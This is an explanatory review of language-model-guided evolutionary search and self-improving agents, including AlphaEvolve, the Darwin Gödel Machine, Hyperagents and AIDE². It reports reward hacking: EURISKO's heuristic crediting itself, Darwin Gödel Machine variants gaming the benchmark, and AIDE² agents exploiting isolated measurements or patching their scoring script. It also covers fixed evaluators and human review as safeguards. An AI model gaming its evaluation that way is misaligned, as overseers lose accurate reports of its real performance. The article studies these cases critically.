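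His idea explains where raw material could come from, but not why so many systems stop using it. Ray had to run Tierra to discover what its programs would do to one another, yet Tierra still stalled. For evolution to continue, some of the complex behaviour must also be useful and reachable through small changes. In POET, useful changes kept appearing for longer once the courses had a richer representation. It remains a conjecture that a system could keep extending its own supply of useful changes indefinitely.

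## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

Most of the systems described so far made mutations at random, and a random change to a program usually breaks it or has no effect. LLM-guided evolution keeps the loop of copying, scoring and selection but has a large language model write the changed programs. The model has learned to predict text, including code written by people, so the changes it proposes look more like a programmer's. A surprising result can then come from the search or from something the model had already learned.

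### Edits learned from programmers

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random mutations with those proposed by a language model. The test used a short program meant to add four binary digits and return the remainder after dividing the sum by two. The researchers put up to five bugs in it and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. Each of the first four bugs misnamed a variable in the sum, and the fifth changed the two to a three. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, small even for 2022, could fix all five at once.

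This model had learned from GitHub, a site where programmers store code with a record of each change. Each record contains the old file, a short message describing the change, and the change itself. The model learned to predict the change from the file and the message. To get a mutation, the group gave the model a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

Random mutation does badly here because it must find each repair independently and, as with EQU, the odds fall steeply when several changes must occur together. A model that is likely to correct one variable name is also likely to correct the others, so its repairs tend to occur together. The model's success rate dropped only with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind. Because a model can make several coordinated changes at once, it needs fewer intermediate steps.

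The group's main experiment combined the model with MAP-Elites in Sodarace, a simulation of two-dimensional walking robots. The model had seen no Sodarace programs in training. Starting from one mediocre hand-designed robot, the system produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build walking robots. The group then used these programs to train another model to write programs for robots suited to a given terrain.

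Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch as keeping its programs in separate groups, called islands, and putting high-scoring ones in the model's prompt. FunSearch found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, which studies how large a collection can get without containing some forbidden pattern. It also found a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as the first time a language model's code had helped to discover provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

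### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch evolved single functions, while its successor AlphaEvolve can evolve whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present it as a system in which several language models improve an algorithm by editing its code directly. The user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluator. The initial program is typically a naive solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians use the system. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

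1. The system stores the initial program in a database, which serves as its archive.
2. It draws earlier programs from the database and combines them with instructions to make a prompt.
3. Language models respond with changes to the code. A fast model, Gemini Flash, supplies many ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, supplies more considered suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs each changed program and scores it.
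5. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2. Islands or MAP-Elites keep the stored programs varied.

AlphaEvolve differs in kind from older evolutionary searches only in that a language model proposes the mutations. The evaluator still determines which programs survive, so AlphaEvolve can exploit a faulty score just as GenProg did.

### Results in mathematics and in Google's data centres

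AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved on it for 14, which leaves two where it did worse.

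Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices can be broken down in five stages, so multiplying them takes 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications, compared with 49⁵ (about 282 million) for Strassen's method. The number of multiplications for N by N matrices grows as N to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method.

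Mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents, but these are impractical at any realistic size. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to this theoretical problem too, using it to rewrite a program that searches for an upper limit on the exponent. Each version of the program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting from the best solution its parent had found. The researchers then converted the final solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly, which rules out rounding errors and number overflows like the one that gave Feldt's aircraft controllers nearly perfect scores.

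AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have free processors, which are stranded until a job arrives that can use them. Google says the new rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of its computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix routine used to train the Gemini models, which Google says shortened their training by about 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it has slightly improved the process that produces its own successors. But faster training does not by itself make a Gemini model better at proposing edits.

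Anyone can check the 48-multiplication method by working through the algebra, but the data-centre figures come only from Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, says that algorithms optimised by the system now run in critical parts of the company's infrastructure. This is some evidence that the gains were real, since a company has little reason to keep a scheduling rule that performs worse.

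People did a good deal of the work behind AlphaEvolve's results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months refining goals and constraints before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions to their problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026). The 2026 paper also reports that the earlier study found that a good formulation, or telling the system about a relevant theorem, could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

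Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other groups have built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another and claims to match or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The approach therefore works outside Google, but we can't tell from the final scores which part of it produces the gains.

### What the edits change

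Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded every program and edit in 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs covered four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from programming competitions. One of the models also sorted the edits into nine types, and an edit could belong to several. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers and chose exactly the same labels for 74.5 per cent of them.

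The most common type of edit changed numbers in the program, such as a step size or the number of restarts, without changing the method. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that added or removed an external library had 3.58 times the odds, but there were only 104 of them, and this was the one type on which the model and the human labeller agreed poorly.

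The searches also restored code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the added lines repeated a line that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old line a few iterations later, deleted it again and restored it again. The share of repeated lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues call the repeated lines byte-identical, but according to their appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats is probably lower.

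How researchers ask for a mutation also affects what kind they get. On one competition task, 20 per cent of the lines one model changed were lines the lineage had previously deleted, with only the numbers adjusted. That share fell to 2 per cent when the model had to write out the whole program instead of listing its changes.

Each run made about 100 edits, but the best program was typically only six edits away from the initial program in mathematics and four in the competition tasks. Most edits were on branches that contributed nothing to the winner. In Avida, by contrast, EQU first appeared between 51 and 721 steps after the ancestor. The steps are not equivalent, because an Avida mutation usually changed one instruction, while a model can rewrite a whole routine.

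To see how much of the progress came from adjusting numbers, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the numbers in them. They used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on the results so far. With 24 tests per program, 22 of the programs improved their scores. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the complete run, and 13 did at least as well. In one case, the full run had reached a score of 0.521, and a program taken from the middle of it reached 0.886 after tuning.

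On these mathematical tasks, ordinary tuning could replace much of what the language model did late in a run, but the experiment doesn't show that it could replace the earlier edits, which gave the programs their structure.

Some of the gains on competition tasks disappeared on new tests. During a run, the search has access only to a program's score on public tests, but the contest uses private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues scored 30 combinations of framework and problem on the private tests. In nine, the public score rose but the private score fell, and about as many improved on both. On one problem, OpenEvolve's best program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. Selection had favoured programs that suited the particular public tests, so part of their score was the error term E in the model S = V + E.

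### Simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues asked whether all the methods for choosing parents and keeping variety are needed. Their first baseline requests many programs from a language model independently and keeps the best one. Their second works in rounds, and after the first round, the prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

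They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using ShinkaEvolve in place of AlphaEvolve because ShinkaEvolve's code is public. Each method had a budget of 20 dollars per problem for models from the Gemini 2.5 family. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows results for a selection of four problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

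| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

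The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch one more sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve's result of 593 is far above anything the cheaper methods found, so simple sampling with 20 dollars cannot account for all its successes. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison can't show how much its search contributed. Gideoni and colleagues could also afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, and results vary considerably between runs. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) names this variation and cost as the two main obstacles to using such systems.

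How people set up a problem often mattered more than which method they used. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods improved the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482, so the new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes hints such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

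Gideoni and colleagues also used the methods to design scaffolds for answering questions from a mathematics competition. The selected scaffolds had looked good partly by luck, and their accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on new questions. The accuracy of a hand-written scaffold, which asks the model each question several times and takes the most common answer, fell by only about 5 per cent, and it did better on the new questions than every scaffold chosen by the usual procedure. Testing the most promising scaffolds more often before choosing one largely solved the problem, even with independent sampling.

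### A model that evolves Core War programs

Core War is a harder test of search because language models have probably seen little Redcode. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) first measured what a model could do without evolution. They gave a short manual to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to write programs. On average, a program written in one attempt beat only 1.7 per cent of 294 programs by human players.

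The researchers then evolved a separate program against each of the 294 human-written opponents, with the model proposing 1,000 mutations per run. Of these opponents, 89.1 per cent lost to at least one evolved program. But each evolved program was a specialist, and on average it beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of the opponents.

This improvement could come from evolution or just from trying more programs. The closest comparison in the experiment is a set of eight programs written without evolution, which together beat 22.1 per cent of the human ones, but eight attempts are a weak baseline for runs of 1,000 mutations. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues replaced MAP-Elites with a version that kept only one program at a time. Performance fell, so at least preserving variety helped.

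The full method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. It makes the challenge harder in successive rounds:

1. The process starts with one program as the opponent.
2. The model mutates programs, and MAP-Elites keeps the best of each type. The types depend on how many processes a program starts and how much of the memory it uses.
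3. Each candidate fights the winners of all earlier rounds together in one shared memory.
4. The best candidate wins the round and joins the opponents for the next.

In each battle, a fixed number of points is divided over time among the programs still running. A battle between two programs has two points. If one crashes halfway through, each gets half a point for the first half and the survivor gets a full point for the second, so the survivor wins 1.5 to 0.5. A program can therefore score by surviving or by eliminating its opponents early.

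Kumar and colleagues ran this process 96 times, each time from a different human program. They tested the winners of each round one-on-one against 317 human programs. The share of human programs that a winner beat or tied rose over the rounds, even though selection never used these battles. One of the better winners beat 80 per cent of the human programs. Runs in which candidates faced the last ten winners produced 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than runs in which they faced only the previous winner. Rosin and Belew's hall of fame also tests candidates against past winners.

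Winners from different runs also became more alike in behaviour, as measured by their scores against each of the human programs. This convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues saw it only when they combined many runs. The winners' code did not become more alike. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution in nature, where separate lineages have evolved eyes by different genetic routes.

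Some convergence is to be expected when selection favours beating a wide range of opponents, because a strategy that works against most of them will score well in any run. Another possible cause is that all 96 runs used the same language model. If the model had kept producing much the same program, the code should have converged too, which it did not. But the measure of code similarity was a general-purpose summary of the text, which could miss similarities in how the programs work. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated model would be a better test.

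### Search and prior knowledge

Sampling a language model repeatedly and independently gives an estimate of what it contributes without evolution. In several of the mathematical problems that Gideoni and colleagues tested, this did about as well as a full evolutionary system. Random search also did well in BFF once somebody had chosen byte frequencies that made working programs much more common. A language model changes the odds far more than that choice did, because its training makes whole expressions and algorithms more likely to appear. People who are surprised by what it finds may be underestimating how often it would write something similar without evolution.

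Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 steps at which a search run had found a new best program, and gave a model the prompt from each step ten more times. The model almost never reproduced the original program exactly, but it typically wrote a different one that achieved about 76 per cent of the original's score. Much of the gain was therefore available to any model that saw the same prompt. The prompt itself was partly a product of the search, because it contained programs that had survived earlier selection.

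A language model can introduce methods that are new to a run but were already in its training data. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved strategies for a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of three boats. The best strategies used methods that none of the four hand-written starting programs had, such as looking several moves ahead and using a weighted average to predict where an opponent will go. Both are standard techniques that the model could easily have encountered in training. The search's contribution was finding which techniques win this game. Strategies that ShinkaEvolve evolved against a fixed set of opponents won 78 per cent of games against those opponents but only 34 per cent against new ones. Strategies from the group's own system, which added each new champion to the set of opponents, won 62 per cent against new ones.

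Prior knowledge can also narrow a search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen language models push programs towards particular structures, and that systems since *Evolution through Large Models* have included ways to preserve variety. Random mutation has no preference for familiar code, which helps explain how Thompson's circuit came to use cells with no connection to its output. An engineer would have been unlikely to suggest such a design, and the same is probably true of a model trained on engineers' work.

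A model can overcome some of these limits by collecting its own evidence. Peng and colleagues let a model write and run small experiments on its program before submitting it for scoring. With all three models they tried, this produced better programs for bin packing and factory scheduling than the same system without experiments. The model couldn't see the official test cases, so the gain came from cases it had generated itself.

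The balance between knowledge from training and search therefore varies from task to task. On problems where independent draws already do well, knowledge from training seems to explain much of the success, and people supplied much of the rest by choosing the formulation. Search matters more in Core War, where the model's first attempts nearly always lost. AlphaEvolve's matrix result required both. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods, and a model could have learned the optimisation techniques for such a program from existing code. But no published method for complex 4 by 4 matrices had used 48 multiplications and also worked on larger matrices, so the search had to find the numbers that make such a method work.

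## What happens when the evolving program is the one that makes improvements?

AlphaEvolve slightly shortened the training of the language models it runs on, but it did not change its own human-written loop, which includes the code that picks parents and writes prompts. Other systems can change some of that code. Their improvements can then compound, meaning that later versions are better at making improvements as well as at the task. Most experiments measure only performance on the task, so a rising score doesn't show that improvements are compounding.

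### EURISKO

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote EURISKO, a program that edited its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Heuristics, which Lenat calls "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics*, steer a program towards plausible options and away from implausible ones. His earlier program AM had used them to make discoveries in mathematics. In his paper *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes AM's eventual failure to its inability to find new heuristics, so he gave EURISKO heuristics for finding others.

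According to an article about the program on the discussion site LessWrong, progress was slow until Lenat devised a language that broke each heuristic into smaller parts. This probably made a small change to a working heuristic more likely to produce another working heuristic.

Lenat tested EURISKO on Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight battles with them. He typed in the rules, left the program to simulate battles against itself overnight, and entered the resulting fleet in a tournament. Most opponents surrendered within minutes, and one resigned without firing a shot. Lenat said he had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and he won again.

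Some of the new heuristics behaved like viruses. EURISKO made more use of heuristics that had created other useful ones, and one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of heuristics that were already doing well. It could do this because heuristics could edit the record of which heuristic had created which. Preventing the program from editing its scoring prevents this kind of exploit, but the program can still exploit a badly chosen score.

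It is unclear how much EURISKO contributed to the success. Lenat checked the results each morning and sometimes deleted errors and unpromising heuristics or added new ones. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* reports that the program discovered its design principles itself, "with some help from its inventor". So Lenat was part of the selection process, and nobody compared his results with those of an unattended run. He also kept the source code confidential during his lifetime, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment. Copies were found in public archives in 2023. The tournament wins are good evidence that Lenat and EURISKO together designed strong fleets, but weak evidence that EURISKO was getting better at finding heuristics.

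### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a much stricter design in 2003. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes by whatever measure the designer supplied. A lucky test result could not lead to a bad rewrite, because the machine relies on proofs instead of tests. The guarantee still depends on the designer correctly describing the machine, its surroundings and its goal.

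Useful changes rarely come with proofs that they help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained, and there is no known theory for predicting which. A real Gödel machine would probably spend nearly all its time searching for proofs and hardly ever change itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable implementation was not feasible until capable language-model agents arrived, and those agents rely on tests.

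### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent is a Python program built around a language model, and its code determines which tools the model has, what prompts it receives and how it approaches a task. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Since an agent can edit code, it can edit its own.

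1. The computer picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

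An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents the search has not explored much. The table shows the result for an archive of three imaginary agents.

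| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely parent, because it has already had four chances. Even the weakest agent may produce the next child.

### Scores, ablations and cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Part of the gain on the 50 tasks probably came from luck or from fitting those particular tasks.

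The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and for replacing a particular piece of text. They also began making several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and having a language model choose the best one. Programmers who build coding agents by hand use similar techniques, so the individual inventions would not have surprised an expert, though the order in which they appeared would have been harder to predict. The score fell at two steps in the best SWE-bench agent's lineage, much as the Avida lineage that led to EQU included harmful mutations.

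To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team removed or changed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

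Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit handicapped every edit after it. Self-modification helped too, but about three fifths of the gain on each benchmark appeared even when the first agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the remaining difference is five tasks out of 50, or ten percentage points. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so chance variation in the full system is unlikely to explain that gap. The SWE-bench comparison is less certain, since a single run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about 22,000 dollars, against about 10,000 for one without self-modification or without the archive.

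The improvements carried over unevenly to other settings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used during evolution, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. On Polyglot, with the same newer model, the evolved agent scored only slightly higher than the first, at 36.8 per cent compared with 35.6. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the gains generalise, but the Polyglot agent seems to have adapted mostly to the weaker model it evolved with.

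The model that proposed improvements could also see the benchmark's hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and found no agent that had memorised answers. However, Ganesan (2026) notes in *Infinity Machine* that the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers documented cases of gaming, in which variants improved the measured score without fixing the fault.

### Letting the editing procedure change

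In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the instructions for diagnosing a failure never changed. People had written them for coding, where an agent that performs better is plausibly also better at editing code. There is no similar reason to expect an agent that gets better at judging scientific papers to get better at editing code. Jenny Zhang and a partly different team addressed this in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which puts two agents into a single program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself.

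On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the old one, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The team also evolved agents for two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows each method's median scores on unseen test tasks over five runs.

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
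|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents scored higher than the hand-adapted version on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The method's clearest benefit is therefore that it did not need to be adapted by hand. On paper decisions, the first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the later gain came from learning to use that format.

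During the runs, meta agents added code that recorded scores across generations and kept notes for later generations. According to one note, generation 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two. In an ordinary evolutionary search, the only record of such information is which genomes survive.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in one respect. During a search, its agent can change how it selects parents and which candidates it keeps, as well as its tools and memory. It can also undo a change that turns out badly. Organon outperformed the search systems it was compared with on all ten problems from one programming benchmark. This comparison shows that the whole system works well, but not whether its later revisions were better than its earlier ones.

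### Selection on a hidden grade

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, evolves agents that do machine-learning research, such as training a model to reach a higher accuracy. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for a set of tasks within a fixed budget. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution per task at the end. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if the solutions score better on data that the research agent never sees. A research agent therefore gains nothing by merely fitting the public score, and the fixed budget prevents it from gaining by using more resources.

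An eight-day run tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used for selection, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks.

The seven acceptances are not far from what chance would produce, though Srikanth and colleagues present them as a sustained trend. If 100 agents had unrelated random grades, the second would beat the first with a probability of one half, the third would beat both with a probability of one third, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 4.2, so a run with no accumulation would set about four new records on average. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. The results on the four outside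 benchmarks are much better evidence that the rewrites helped.

The evolved agent spread its attempts over five strategies, with names such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", instead of always working on its best solution. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made typical prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter. Other additions did nothing, such as a rule meant to avoid picking solutions with a lucky high score. When the researchers replayed that rule on completed runs, it never changed the choice. Such useless code resembles the bloat in genetic programming. Srikanth and colleagues say they can't tell which parts of the agent matter.

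Selection on the private grade may also have reduced cheating. In a separate test, agents had to speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code, and the researchers checked whether each gain survived when the code ran inside a real training program. The first agent had exploited the isolated measurement in 55 per cent of cases and the last agent in 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the engineers' agent. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between 32 and 39 per cent is about 12 cases versus 15. Nobody has identified which rewrite caused the drop from the first agent to the last.

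One rewrite changed how the evaluation ran, even though the private data stayed hidden. A scoring script failed every test case whenever one crashed, and the evolved agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch could also raise the agent's own grade, so selection may have kept it for that reason.

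### A system whose discoveries came from the unmodified version

The Infinity Machine, built by the independent researcher Harish Ganesan, clearly separates what can change from what cannot. Its "genome" contains prompts, tools, notes on past work and the procedure for editing the genome. Its "kernel", which no agent can write to, contains the scoring programs, the hidden data and the rules for accepting a change. The kernel accepts a new genome only if its scores don't fall noticeably and it costs at most 1.5 times as much as the current one. A person has to review any change that raises the score by more than 0.3, which is sensible because so large a gain may well be an exploit.

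Ganesan reports four results beyond the published state of the art in quantum information, including a smaller circuit for preparing a particular error-corrected state. None came from self-improvement. The system tested one new genome of its own, which added four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The new genome scored 0.944, compared with 0.927 for the original, but cost 2.02 times as much, so the kernel rejected it. Ganesan writes that he does not yet have evidence that the system improves itself on these problems.

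Ganesan made the most important changes, rewriting the list of search strategies after seeing which ones failed. The first mathematics session with the new list produced one of the four discoveries. Someone who saw only the results and the label "self-improving" could easily have credited the wrong process, as may have happened with EURISKO.

### Values as a fixed part of the system

The fixed parts of a system can still influence what it builds. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave a coding agent a short statement of values and restored it before every session so the agent could not alter it. The agent improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each, keeping only its code, tools and written notes between sessions.

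The statements came from a psychological theory that arranges human values in two opposing pairs: openness to change and conservation, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence (concern for others). One control had no values, and the other had irrelevant text of similar length. Each version ran ten times on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the game 2048. The next table compares final scores on unseen data with those of agents given no values. The effect is the chance that a run with the statement beats a run without it, minus the chance of the reverse.

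| Statement | Effect, all six tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | below 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

An effect of +0.38 means that, ignoring ties, a run with the openness statement wins about 69 per cent of the time. On a programming contest problem, all ten openness runs beat all ten conservation runs. On 2048, openness gave no advantage. The agents' programs also differed in size, complexity and choice of algorithm.

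The word "values" may suggest more than the experiment tested. The openness statement is advice about how to search, with an instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over small adjustments. It resembles the "aggressive rewrite" strategy in AIDE² and fits Ganesan's finding that proposals made under a "conservative" strategy sometimes returned the starting solution unchanged. The experiment shows that a few sentences of general advice can affect both the score and the design when the task and the model stay the same.

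Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own values. The differences in performance then shrank, because the best-performing values did worse and the worst-performing ones did better. In this case, making another part of the system changeable did not produce a general improvement.

### What the systems could not change

The table compares the six language-model systems.

| System | What could change | What stayed fixed |
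|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Model weights, benchmarks, parent selection, diagnosis instructions |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Model weights, evaluator, parent selection in the main experiments |
| Organon | Search method, tools, memory, the agent's main loop | Official evaluator, number of attempts |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Model weights, private grade, rule of keeping the best agent, and in the main run the agent that made the edits |
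| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, notes, editing procedure | Model weights, scoring programs, hidden data, acceptance rules |
| Values experiment | The program being improved, tools, notes | Model weights, values, scoring, rule of continuing from the last saved version |

None of these systems retrained its language model. Zhang and colleagues mention retraining as a possible extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it would cost far more than editing code. The systems therefore improved how an agent uses a model, and the model's abilities limit how much that can improve the agent.

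The official evaluator stayed fixed because a system that could rewrite it could raise its own score by weakening the test. One of EURISKO's heuristics similarly gained credit by changing the program's own records.

### Are later versions better improvers?

A direct test of compounding gives an early and a late version the same program to improve and the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues did this for Hyperagents with a measure called improvement@k. A meta agent, which may not edit itself during the test, produces up to k new task agents. Its score is the gain from the starting task agent to the best new one:

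improvement@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of the starting agent)

The team took meta agents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards and set them a new job, improving an agent that grades solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. With k = 50, the results were:

| Parts taken from the evolved program | Median improvement@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
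| None | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the evolved meta agents were better than the original at making improvements, on a kind of task that was new to them. But the original was deliberately simple, and the starting task agent again scored zero because its answers had the wrong format. Much of the gain could have come from fixing the format, which would have let the language model's existing ability show in the score. When one of the evolved meta agents instead started from a good hand-written grader, 200 iterations raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

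The advantage also faded when both sides could keep editing themselves. After 200 iterations, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this result may show improvements compounding, but a head start explains it at least as well, since strong compounding should have widened the gap.

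Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test on AIDE². In the main run, the engineers' agent had made every edit to the evolving agents. The test put one of the evolved agents, from step 47, in charge of editing and compared it with the engineers' agent. Both editors started from the same research agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved editor and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved editor got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion and say that more would be prohibitively expensive.

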